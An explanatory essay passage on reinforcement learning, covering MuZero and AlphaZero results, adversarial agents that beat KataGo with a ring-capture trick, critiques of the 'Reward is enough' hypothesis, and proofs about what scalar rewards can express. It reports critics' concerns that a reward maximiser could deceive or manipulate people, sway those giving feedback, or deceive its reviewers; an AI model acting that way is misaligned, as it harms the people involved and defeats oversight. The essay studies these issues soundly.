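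The learned model was also more reliable in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving when its search time was raised to 10 seconds per move, from about a tenth of a second in training. It played as well as AlphaZero, which searched using the real rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the Atari models were less accurate.

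### What the reward did and what the designers supplied

The four programs provide good evidence that a very simple reward can lead to complex knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's only reward was the result of each game. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it could handle the basics of territory, influence and the life and death of groups. It rediscovered standard professional corner sequences, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. AlphaZero found all 12 of the most popular human chess openings on its own.

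It is harder to argue that reward alone did this, because the designers built in the tree search and the programs depended on it heavily. AlphaGo Zero's network, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, 2,130 points lower than with it. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network also reached that rating by training on the results of searches.

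Schrittwieser and colleagues tested more directly how much search contributed, using Ms. Pac-Man. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training the same, but replaced learning from search with Q-learning, the method behind DQN. The agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The game and its reward had not changed, so the difference came from the learning method, which people had chosen.

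Self-play also solved the problem of rare rewards that had caused DQN to fail on Montezuma's Revenge. A Go program that plays at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so it receives rewards from the start of training. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the task at about the right difficulty. Few problems outside games automatically provide a well-matched opponent.

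The reward was also exact, because the rules of Go determine who won a finished game and winning was all the designers wanted. There is no comparable rule for judging whether an essay is good or a medical treatment is wise. Mathematics is closer to Go because software can check a formal proof, and DeepMind later used this in AlphaProof.

Finally, these systems could practise without limit. MuZero learned to plan without a perfect simulator, which partly answers the objection that these methods need one, but it still needed a game it could play over and over. Its Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than 10 years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that needed less play reached a median of 731% with 38 days per game, the same amount DQN had in 2015. That could be practical for some tasks in the physical world, but not for one in which each failure breaks a robot or injures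 somebody.

Reward still mattered, because with a random reward the same search and the same millions of games would have taught the programs nothing useful. The results support the claim that reward can replace human examples when combined with a well-chosen learning method and a suitable environment, but they do not show that reward would lead an agent to develop planning if nobody had built it in.

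### How bad players beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested whether self-play produces a robust player. It might be expected to, because any weakness gives the opponent a way to win, so the player should learn to remove it. The paper studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, whose training closely follows AlphaZero's.

They trained a second program, the attacker, to win against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond, but could not inspect the network's weights. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played KataGo instead of itself and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

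A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, where most people would regard them as already lost, and KataGo passed. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, those stones kept the territory from counting as KataGo's, so the attacker won. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

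They trained another attacker against the corrected program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

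The attacker plays badly enough that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then used the trick without computer help. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, and even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the same trick against several more strong Go programs.

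DeepMind's own method also appears to be vulnerable to opponents trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of its games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

Self-play rewards a program for beating opponents like itself. If neither copy tends to build rings of stones and attack them, the program gets little practice at judging them, and more self-play won't expose the mistake. The reward was correct, but the games covered too little of what can happen in Go. The Atari agents that tracked the opponent's bat instead of the ball had a similar problem.

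The attacker is an equal problem for the idea that maximising reward leads to broad ability, because how much an agent must learn depends on how demanding its environment is. The attacker is also an RL agent, and it earned almost the highest possible return in an environment where its only opponent was KataGo. One trick was enough to do this, so it never had to learn to play Go well.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version running 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move.

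In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was one that KataGo's developer had been running for over a year. A newly trained attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version with a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

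For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

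The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, which its developer had suggested might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games.

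That result makes the original network design an unlikely explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning, and they suggest training against more varied opponents. AlphaGo did this to a small extent in its second stage, when it played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to avoid adapting too closely to the current one, but AlphaZero played only its latest version.

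## The 2021 hypothesis that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

AlphaZero had no separate training in openings, tactics or endgames, but it became good at all three because it needed them to win. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at DeepMind, extended this idea to intelligence as a whole. Their paper, *Reward is enough*, reports no experiments. Lecture slides from McGill University describe it as a thought experiment about whether one goal could account for abilities that researchers usually study separately.

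Researchers had tended to give each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Such an objective describes what an ability does but not why an animal has it, and someone still has to combine the separate abilities into one system. Silver and colleagues think a single goal solves both problems. For example, an animal that needs to avoid being eaten has a reason to tell crocodiles from logs, and it learns to do so as part of deciding where to swim.

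### The argument and the conjecture

The argument has four steps:

1. Some environments, including the natural world, are so complex that an agent needs many different abilities to earn a high return in them.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. The complexity comes from the environment, so the reward can be simple, and many different rewards would call for much the same abilities.
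4. One simple reward in a rich enough environment is therefore enough to yield all the abilities associated with intelligence.

Silver and colleagues claim that an agent would learn to speak grammatically while pursuing some other goal, because speaking well helps it reach that goal. This is a stronger claim than one they also accept, that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a point for every grammatical sentence.

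None of the four steps explains how an agent comes to maximise reward. Silver and colleagues address this with a separate conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will, in practice, develop general intelligence. No designer can foresee everything a long-lived agent will meet, so the agent must be able to discover its own behaviour. They argue that if it can keep adjusting that behaviour to increase its return, it must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires.

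The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. For example, a perfect kitchen robot might have to understand speech, but perhaps no learning algorithm would produce such a robot within a thousand years. Sutton made a similar distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. When Hanson asked why the paper did not explain how agents build models of the world, Sutton replied that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". The conjecture, rather than the hypothesis, would make the paper a plan for building AGI, and Silver and colleagues say that it offers a complete pathway if correct.

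### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

The paper's first example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To keep hunger down all year, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. Handling them varies with the circumstances, since a nut may lie under leaves or snow and the squirrel may be old or injured. The squirrel also needs some social intelligence, because other animals steal nuts, and a squirrel that bluffs about its hiding places keeps more of its nuts. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need most of the same abilities.

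Squirrels already exist, so the squirrel example can only show that their known abilities fit the hypothesis. The kitchen robot is closer to a prediction, because Silver and colleagues claim that maximising cleanliness, which a person might judge in occasional inspections, "must" yield perception, memory, motor control, language and social intelligence.

Glukhov (2022), a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, answers in *Reward is not enough* that it need not, because the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Glukhov concludes that people must set the robot's prohibitions in advance, since it can hardly learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

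The objection also works without the violence. A robot could keep the kitchen spotless by locking the door, and it would never have to recognise a plate. Step 2 therefore applies only to abilities that every high-scoring behaviour needs, and an easy shortcut can make most abilities unnecessary. The best reply is that people in a real household would block such shortcuts. The family would unlock the door, and the inspector could refuse to reward a kitchen that nobody can use. This answers the objection in the kitchen example, but only because the people involved know what the robot is for.

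The pebble collector example is meant to show that the choice of reward matters little. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs to recognise pebbles, pick them up and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it needs somewhere to store them and an understanding of how waves and tides move them. It could then persuade people to help and use vehicles to carry larger loads. When the supply of natural pebbles limits its progress, it could quarry rock and shape new ones, invent better technology for collecting them, or build a corporation to do the work.

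The later stages depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which the designer also chooses. Suppose the agent can collect one pebble per step indefinitely, or spend 1,000 steps founding a company and collect none during that time. With a discount rate of 0.99, the company is worth founding only if it then brings in more than about 23,000 pebbles per step. With the same reward but a discount rate of 0.9999, an 11% improvement would be enough. The later stages also depend on the reward having no upper limit, since an agent that needed only one bucket of pebbles would have no use for a company.

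### Language, social intelligence and general intelligence

Silver and colleagues treat language as a kind of action. An agent that understands the warning "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get an object without walking to it. If an agent's food depends on other agents, it may have to follow complicated directions, negotiate, and build relationships that make later negotiations easier. On this view, an agent would acquire the full range of language because each part helps it influence others and earn more reward.

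"Reward is enough" acknowledges that models trained to predict text were already doing well at grammar, summaries and dialogue, but argues that prediction may not be enough to produce the full range of human language abilities. People use language together with sight and gesture, as when two of them carry an awkward object through a door. They also use it to get results, as when a salesperson learns which words sell. The most useful words depend on the speaker's situation, so a miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks and a farmer about soil. Finally, no collection of text can cover every future event, such as a new disease, so speakers have to work out what to say as they go.

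Social intelligence receives similar treatment. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead consider one agent, for which everybody else is part of the environment. This can bring a higher return, because the agent can exploit an opponent's weakness, as the program that beat KataGo did. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, an agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter:

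(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × −1) = 0.25 per round

Once the opponent notices, the agent has to become unpredictable again. Silver and colleagues expect environments with several learning agents to require bluffing and hiding information.

In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland says this account of social life leaves out the bonds that mammals and birds form and the great danger they put themselves in to protect their young. She suggests extending the reward from the individual to "me-and-mine", but does not consider this a major criticism and is inclined to see the paper as a milestone.

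Silver and colleagues propose that general intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a single complex environment, whereas Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance across many environments. An animal has one continuous life, in which it must forage, fight and flee without being told when one task ends and the next begins. A fruit-eater may find a new tree every day, get injured, or live through a drought, and each time it must apply what it learned in different circumstances. An artificial agent that only had to keep its battery charged might face a similar variety of subgoals.

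The Atari and Go programs, whose networks each learned a single game, are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. "Reward is enough" describes its examples as far narrower than the environments animals face, and according to the McGill slides, most environments in RL research are not rich enough.

### The case against prediction, imitation, evolution and stored data

Silver and colleagues also argue that the main alternatives could not be enough. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience, but gives it no basis for choosing actions. A chess player who could foresee the consequences of every move would still need a goal to prefer one move over another.

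Supervised learning from human examples does show a system which actions people chose. Silver and colleagues accept that, with enough data, every human ability might conceivably emerge this way. But they object that imitation can't prepare a system for goals and environments that people never had, and may limit it to behaviour already in the data. They see a similar problem with learning from any fixed store of experience, since even a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the steps for building a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its ideas, notice where its knowledge fails and gather the experience it lacks.

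"Reward is enough" treats evolution as a special case of its hypothesis, with reproductive success as the reward and mutation as part of the search method. Designers of artificial agents can choose other rewards and faster methods. Evolution also leaves part of natural intelligence unexplained. It accounts for the brain a baby is born with, but the adult brain may owe much to trial-and-error learning during life.

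Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be slow, and they offer no theoretical guarantee on how much experience an RL agent needs. They say that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and that someone could construct an environment in which learning fails. In their view, agents can make up for infrequent rewards by learning value functions, predicting what they will observe and watching other agents. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat compared trial and error to monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random, telling TechTalks that either might be enough with unlimited time.

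### Whether the hypothesis is circular

Roitblat's deeper objection, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, is that the paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to a character in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In the AIhub interview, Sutton came close to agreeing about the definition, saying that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

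A related complaint is that no observation could refute the hypothesis. The AI researcher Samim Winiger (2021) told CNBC that it was a "somewhat fringe philosophical position, misleadingly presented as hard science". Glukhov, for example, argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial return, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A defender can reply that the innovator's reward includes a sense of calling, and can use Churchland's "me-and-mine" in the same way to explain why parents risk their lives. Each addition is reasonable, but if a reward can be invented afterwards for any behaviour, the hypothesis explains nothing about people.

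Roitblat and Glukhov compare the paper to the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain language through reinforcement. Sutton answered that RL researchers, unlike behaviourists, study the algorithms inside the mind. This describes the field fairly but does not help with the circularity, because the paper, by design, contains very little about those algorithms.

A better reply is that only part of the argument is true by definition. Good reward maximisers may be intelligent by definition, but the claim that keeping a kitchen clean requires memory is factual. Researchers could test it by building a robot that keeps the kitchen clean and then checking separately whether it remembers where the pans go. The word "rich" leaves a loophole, because if the robot managed without memory, a defender could say that the kitchen was too simple. To close it, somebody has to specify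 in advance which tasks require which abilities.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did this for one ability. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, considered agents that can pursue many goals made up of up to n steps. They assumed that the agent's chance of achieving each goal falls short of the best possible chance by no more than a fraction δ. They proved that the agent's choices then contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment, with this limit on the error:

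error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that an action in a given situation leads to a given result. A competent agent's choices can reveal P even if the agent never states a probability. Suppose an observer asks a robot with an unreliable button to choose between two goals for 100 presses: that the button works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If its choice switches when k reaches about 70, the button must work roughly 70% of the time.

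If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 for goals of two steps, which is too loose a limit to be useful, 0.075 for goals of 101 steps, and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 possible situations and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, and the average error shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals.

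The original proof assumed that the agent can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partial observation and randomness, and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain a world model.

These theorems give an exact version of steps 1 and 2, in which some tasks provably require a particular kind of knowledge. But they start from an agent already competent at many goals, whereas the 2021 hypothesis starts from one reward. They would apply to the pebble collector only if collecting pebbles forced it to become good at many long tasks, which is what Silver and colleagues need to show. The theorems also don't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan, and they don't cover language or social intelligence. The hypothesis therefore has some content, but most of that content still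 lacks this kind of support.

### How much the environment and the designers contribute

Another objection is that reward is credited with results that have other causes. Roitblat points out that AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could not throw the board on the floor. Its designers supplied the rules, a way of representing the board and a method of search, and it could not have learned Monopoly. Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among available alternatives. A mouse put in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat.

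Silver and colleagues can agree about the environment, because their argument depends on it. Their title is misleading here, and the McGill slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better one. But an environment has to include more than the surrounding world. If reproduction is the reward and the natural world is the environment, most of the successful organisms have no brain. Glukhov observes that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second.

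The paper's definitions allow an answer to this objection because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. A rooted plant has few actions to choose from, so it has little use for a memory of where it left things. The squirrel's body makes such a memory valuable. This reply is reasonable, but it adds a condition to the claim that intelligence is robust to the choice of reward. A designer who wants general intelligence has to find the right combination of world and body, and the paper gives little guidance beyond the need for complexity.

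Built-in structure is more of a problem for the conjecture than for the hypothesis. The hypothesis is about what a successful agent would be able to do, however that agent came about. "Reward is enough" says that some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may meet a lion before it has had time to learn anything. But the conjecture requires a learning method that works, and in the earlier experiment with Ms. Pac-Man, the same reward produced much weaker play when researchers replaced learning from search with Q-learning.

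Roitblat overstates the case when he says that rewards cannot create alternatives. DQN could only move a bat and AlphaZero could only make legal moves, but both combined these moves into strategies that nobody had given them. MuZero later planned without being given the rules. Designers can evidently leave some of their work to the learning process, but it remains uncertain whether they can leave all of it, including deciding how to represent a new problem, an ability Roitblat regards as the heart of general intelligence.

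### Language models as counter-evidence

Since 2021, language models have provided the most important evidence about the paper's practical claims. They learned to converse, translate, summarise and write programs mainly by predicting text, rather than by being placed in a rich environment where language would emerge because it was useful. Silver and colleagues thought prediction might not produce the broader uses of language, but pretraining has produced far more of them than their discussion suggests.

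This weakens the paper's case against the alternatives and the idea that trial and error is the natural way to obtain broad abilities. It does not refute the hypothesis, because reward and something else could each be enough. Defenders could call accurate prediction a reward, but that would make the hypothesis trivial, since it is meant to be about abilities that arise because they serve other goals.

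Some evidence suggests that reward can produce language from nothing. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which reward-maximising agents developed their own languages, with parts that combine to form larger meanings. Vamplew and colleagues still doubt that a single reward could account for the full complexity of human language, because people use language to do several things at once, such as persuading somebody while keeping their trust.

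Models learn much faster from pretraining than from RL. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks so long that a model writes over a million tokens, or pieces of words, before it learns whether it succeeded. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the chance of success is 50%. At a 1% chance, the average is about 0.08 bits. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. The analysis concludes that RL on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining. Bits don't measure how useful information is, and the result of an attempt shows whether the model's own plan worked, which existing text cannot show. Even so, the gap helps explain why developers pretrain models first.

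The best reply on behalf of reward is that developers went on to use more RL. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that growth in the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities accelerated by 90% in April 2024. A separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, accelerated by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the heavier use of RL and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

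The timing does not show that RL was the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that developers also began to let models use more computing power for each answer. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that RL training had not focused on such conditions. If so, RL improved the skills that developers trained, but this does not show that one simple reward can produce every ability.

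Silver and colleagues could also reply that reward produced human language in the first place and that pretraining copies it. People wrote the training text while trying to sell things, win arguments and cure diseases, so a model that learns from it acquires the results of their efforts. This is consistent with the hypothesis as an account of natural intelligence. For anyone building AI, however, it means that copying those abilities was the quickest way to obtain them. The conjecture then describes a slower route, whose main attraction is that it might lead beyond what people already know.

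### Persuasion, resources and the absence of safety

The paper presents the pebble collector's progress as good news. It lists persuading people alongside understanding tides, and treats quarrying rock and building a corporation as further signs of ability. Silver and colleagues never ask whether the people wanted to help or what else the land was for. The reward depends only on the number of pebbles, so honest payment and deception earn the same reward if they bring in the same number.

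Vamplew and colleagues, who mainly argue that a single number cannot properly represent competing goals, noted that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They were concerned that a paper calling for the development of AGI did not acknowledge the issue. They also gave a less dramatic example, in which software agents trade a household's spare solar power. Bluffing in the market might earn an agent the highest reward, but it would not be acceptable.

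The paper mentions that when people cannot define a goal precisely, they can supply rewards through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire. It treats this as a way to express more kinds of goals and does not discuss whether an agent might learn to influence the people giving the feedback. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the paper also does not suggest which reward would suit an AGI that shares human aims.

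That omission matters more if the hypothesis is correct, because an agent with a badly chosen reward could then become as good at persuading people and acquiring resources as an agent with a well-chosen one.

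## Whether one number can express every goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that every goal has a suitable reward, even if a designer may fail to choose it. DeepMind researchers have done much of the work on whether this is true. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who wrote "Reward is enough" with two others, co-wrote a paper in the same year proving that some tasks have no suitable reward of the usual kind.

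In that paper, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a person called Alice who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. Alice might define the task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must earn a higher return than every other policy.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might consider a few policies great, some good and others dangerous.
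- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a record of the situations the agent met and the actions it took. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

Markov rewards, the standard kind in RL, depend only on the agent's latest step. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, at least one combination of task and environment exists in which no Markov reward can express the task.

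### Doing the same thing twice

A very small example shows why. A robot meets two situations in turn, and in each it can go left or right. Alice wants it to do the same in both and doesn't mind which. Suppose the first situation gives a reward of a for left and b for right, and the second gives c for left and d for right. The four policies then earn:

left, left: a + c

right, right: b + d

left, right: a + d

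right, left: b + c

The two matching policies earn a + b + c + d in total, and so do the two mismatched ones. Both matching policies therefore can't earn more than both mismatched ones, because their total would then be higher. For example, a reward of 1 for each left gives 2 to left-left but 0 to right-right, so an acceptable policy ranks last. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

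Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this example, in which the robot must do something different in each situation. They also mention a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Goals of this form also arise in ordinary settings, such as when a lender must treat two similar applicants alike.

The robot has difficulty because its reward takes no account of the past. If "after going left" and "after going right" count as different situations, a reward of 1 for repeating the last action expresses the goal exactly. But the number of situations grows with the amount the agent has to remember. A goal that depended on the exact sequence of 20 earlier left-or-right choices would involve about a million possible histories. Often a short summary of the past is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*,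 give the agent a running total, so it can pursue goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found sets that no reward could express, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their tasks at random, so this is weak evidence about how often a real designer would meet the problem.

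The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In a test on a small grid with a goal and a fire, the researchers wanted an agent that was extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained with the algorithm's reward learned this quickly, while one trained with the conventional reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm starts from a list of acceptable policies, so Alice must already know what good behaviour looks like. She also needs to know where Bob will work, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

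### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals a reward can express in general. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step, exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

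1. **Completeness:** given any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if everything else about the two gambles is the same.
4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
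5. **Temporal indifference:** putting the same experience before two possible futures can shrink the preference between them by a fixed discount, but cannot reverse it.

The four conditions other than temporal indifference come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Those four are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. Adding temporal indifference allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. The robot that must do the same thing twice violates this condition, because whether left or right is the better second move depends on which way it went first.

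Psychologists have shown that people often break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how the person behaves in pursuing them. They also think no coherent goal can involve preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which seems right. The other conditions are harder to defend because they exclude goals that a reasonable person might keep after careful thought.

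Completeness excludes values that people cannot compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks what common currency could measure both walking on the beach and eating breakfast. Being unable to compare them is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person would choose the walk if it came with a free coffee, whereas someone who can't compare the two might still be unable to rank them.

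The independence axiom rules out some ordinary limits. Suppose a household wants its robot to wash as many dishes as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. A fast method washes 100 dishes a day and breaks 2, and a slow method washes 40 and breaks none. The household prefers the slow method because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a daily coin toss decides whether the robot works or has the day off. The fast method then averages 50 dishes and 1 breakage a day, which is within the limit, and the slow method averages only 20 dishes. The household now prefers the fast method, which violates independence because both methods were combined with the same chance of a day off.

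No fixed penalty for breakages produces what the household wants. Without days off, its best plan is to use each method half the time, washing 70 dishes and breaking 1. With a reward of 1 per dish and a penalty for each breakage, the two methods earn:

fast: 100 − 2 × penalty

slow: 40

If the penalty is below 30, the robot should always use the fast method, and if it is above 30, always the slow one. At exactly 30, both methods and every mixture of them earn 40, so the reward gives the robot no reason to choose half and half. More generally, goals with such limits cannot always be turned into a single reward over the same situations and actions, as the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). A training method can still reach the best plan by raising the penalty when the robot breaks too much and lowering it otherwise, but the robot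 is then no longer maximising one fixed reward.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could ask why the household chose a limit of one breakage a day. If the limit is a rough guess at what plates are worth, the household would do better to state the price of a plate, and a reward could then express the goal. The objection still holds if the household really can't exceed the limit, perhaps because it has few spare plates.

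Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a "safety first" preference under which any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than any safe outcome. They proved that expressing this preference requires two numbers, which the agent compares in order. The agent first maximises the probability of safety, and uses the ordinary reward only to choose between equally safe options. A large penalty for disaster is not equivalent, because with a penalty of 1,000,000 the agent still gains by accepting an extra one-in-a-million risk for any benefit greater than 1.

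People often don't want to rank goals in strict priority either. A taxi that always put safety first would never make a trip, since every trip carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, which may be uncommon. They also acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

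### A separate reward for each objective

Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this debate in 2021, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and that methods for several objectives solve only special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that having a single reward is instead the special case, so an agent built for several rewards can also handle one.

They also point out that weights can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose a taxi can choose between three routes, with these scores for speed and safety:

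| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Back streets | 0 | 10 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 |

A passenger who wants every trip to be reasonably fast and reasonably safe would choose the ring road, but no weights that add up to 1 give it the highest score. It always scores 4, while the better of the extreme routes scores 5 with equal weights and more than 5 with unequal weights.

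This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number could still work. If the taxi's reward for a trip is the lower of its two scores, the ring road earns 4 and the others earn nothing. The designer has to calculate the reward from the complete trip, which again requires some memory of what happened earlier. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a training method for language models that also uses a non-linear formula, in this case to keep critical objectives such as safety above a minimum.

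Separate rewards can express some goals that a single Markov reward can't. The robot that must do the same thing twice could have two rewards. One gives 1 for going left in the first situation and −1 for going left in the second, and the other gives the opposite. Going right earns nothing. Both totals are zero for the matching policies, but one is negative for each mismatched policy. Alice therefore only has to require that neither total falls below zero. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for any set of policies that don't involve chance, some combination of rewards picks out that set. The restriction matters here, because a robot that tossed a coin in each situation would also average zero on both rewards and so meet Alice's requirement.

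Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no common measure for hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds. Having many drives is a weak argument against a single number, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) explain in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, because a fixed formula can combine them. If food matters more to a hungry animal, the formula can treat hunger as part of the animal's situation. Hamidi and Deacon think the real difficulty is that many drives have limits beyond which the animal dies. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit has the same kind of goal as the household with the plates.

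The practical case for separate rewards is stronger. An agent that learns about speed, energy use and safety separately can adapt quickly when its users change their priorities, whereas one trained only on a combined number may have to learn again. It can also report which objectives it sacrificed for others, so people can see whether it misjudged the facts or applied the wrong priorities. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off, then ask a person or shut down safely. People would review what it did and adjust its priorities. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive its reviewers, and separate rewards would not prevent that.

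The standard method of training language models on human feedback still maximises a single reward derived from people's preferences, according to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Reward as one language among several

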